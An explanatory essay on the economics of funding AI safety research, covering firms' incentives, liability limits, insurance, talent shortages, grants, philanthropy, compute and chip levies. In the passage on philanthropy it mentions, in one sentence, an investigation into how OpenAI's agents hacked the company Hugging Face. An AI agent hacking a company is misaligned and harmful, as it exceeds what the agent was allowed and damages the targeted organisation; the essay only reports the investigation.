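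AI companies have their own reasons to pay for safety research, so small budgets outside the companies don't prove that society has too little of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, these are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages its agency's reputation.

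Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every agency, while training that an agency pays for helps only that agency. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

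The provider is more likely to spend too little. In Tsoy's main model, it suffers no direct loss from accidents and gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates. If $2 million of training saved the agencies $3 million, and the provider could capture half of that in higher fees, it would recover only $1.5 million and decline to invest. A legal minimum for safety corrects this, but a very strict one could reduce profits enough to drive the provider out of the market.

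Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Private incentives work best when accidents are common enough for customers to notice and small enough for the company to pay for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these incentives are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or falls on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. The report also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

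Liability has a similar limit because a company can't lose more than it has. A company worth $10 billion with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $1 billion, but its own expected loss is at most $10 million. It would turn down a $50 million safeguard that removed the whole risk.

Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that if the insurer is a mutual, owned by the AI firms it insures, requiring them to join amounts to requiring a joint venture in safety research. In the five-firm example, such a venture could raise spending from 10 to 50. It would raise spending further only to the extent that the policies covered harm to the public.

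### Whether money is still the main limit

Some people in AI safety think the field has enough money but too few people to spend it well. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main constraint on its work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to guide them.

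One reader answered Muehlhauser by naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to review it. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so small donors who act quickly still matter.

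Safety research can be underprovided even when there is a shortage of people to do it. The shortage makes research more expensive, which lowers both the right amount and the amount that firms supply. If a unit of research in the five-firm example cost 2 instead of 1, society should buy 250 units and the firms would buy 5, which is still only a fiftieth of the right amount. A donor who ignored the higher cost would overestimate what a grant could achieve.

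Better evidence could show whether the shortage of people or of money matters more. Doubling the grants would point to a shortage of people if it mainly raised salaries, and to a shortage of money if it produced many more useful results. Funders could also follow the applicants they narrowly rejected. Manifund describes a 2026 round in which grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. If those projects found money elsewhere or would have achieved little, that would support Muehlhauser's view. If they were good but never started, then small projects, at least, are short of money.

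Neither test would show whether companies already do enough safety research. Judging that would require companies to report their safety staff, compute and spending under a common definition, and outsiders to check whether the research reduced risk.

### Which remedy fits which failure

Government grants suit research that benefits everyone but earns nobody a profit. AI Forge, run by the American research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

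Grants can replace private spending as well as add to it. In the original five-firm example, if a government contributed 5, the firms would cut their own spending from 10 to 5, leaving the total at 10. Governments get more for their money when they fund work that firms would not otherwise do, such as preventing rare catastrophes. A public institute can also keep evaluators on its staff, so they don't depend on the companies they examine.

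Philanthropists can move faster than governments. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, work of a kind that no customer pays for.

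However, more than half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026 comes from one organisation, and much of the next wave of funding depends on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a potential $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that several established donors are heavily exposed too.

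Donors who own shares in AI companies may also hesitate to fund work that could hurt those companies. Manifund reports two ways of avoiding this. Coefficient Giving by default donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI.

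Outside researchers may also lack chips. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme, provides computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s for researchers in every field. The European Union's programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and is free for academics. Nvidia promised $250 million of compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $2 per chip per hour, that would keep about 2,900 H100s running continuously for those five years.

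To examine an unreleased model, a researcher needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access, as well as chips. The developer also has to protect the model while outsiders study it.

When developers share information, they duplicate less work and learn of dangers sooner. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in 2023, and in March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much they have helped. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, a much smaller effort, began with a little over $10 million, named its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down.

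Inspections between competitors could address the weakest-link problem more directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections among leading laboratories. Tallinn has promised $5 million outright and up to $5 million more if other donors contribute twice as much. Manifund has not mentioned a winner so far.

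Disclosure duties fix a different failure: customers, insurers and regulators can't reward safety they can't observe. These duties cost little compared with research grants, and requiring companies to report safety spending would fill the largest gap in the figures. But disclosure protects people only if someone can act on it. A person at risk from an engineered virus, for example, can't avoid that risk by choosing a more careful AI company.

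Matching funds encourage firms to spend more while letting them choose the projects. A one-for-one match halves the cost of research to a firm, so in the five-firm example it raises the total from 10 to 20, just as the private return did. To reach 500, the government would have to pay 98 cents of every dollar. At that rate, firms would be tempted to label any product improvement as safety research, and direct grants would be simpler.

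A levy on chips would make AI developers pay for research that they have little reason to fund voluntarily. Jones raises the idea of taxing graphics processors to pay for safety research, without setting a rate. Chips suit a tax because governments can count them and hold buyers responsible. If buyers spent $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 1% levy would raise $3 billion, more than all thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. The levy would also fall on hospitals and universities unless they were exempt, and some buyers would move their data centres abroad to avoid it. The recipient would still need experienced people to spend the money, so part of the first year's revenue should probably go to training grantmakers and senior researchers.
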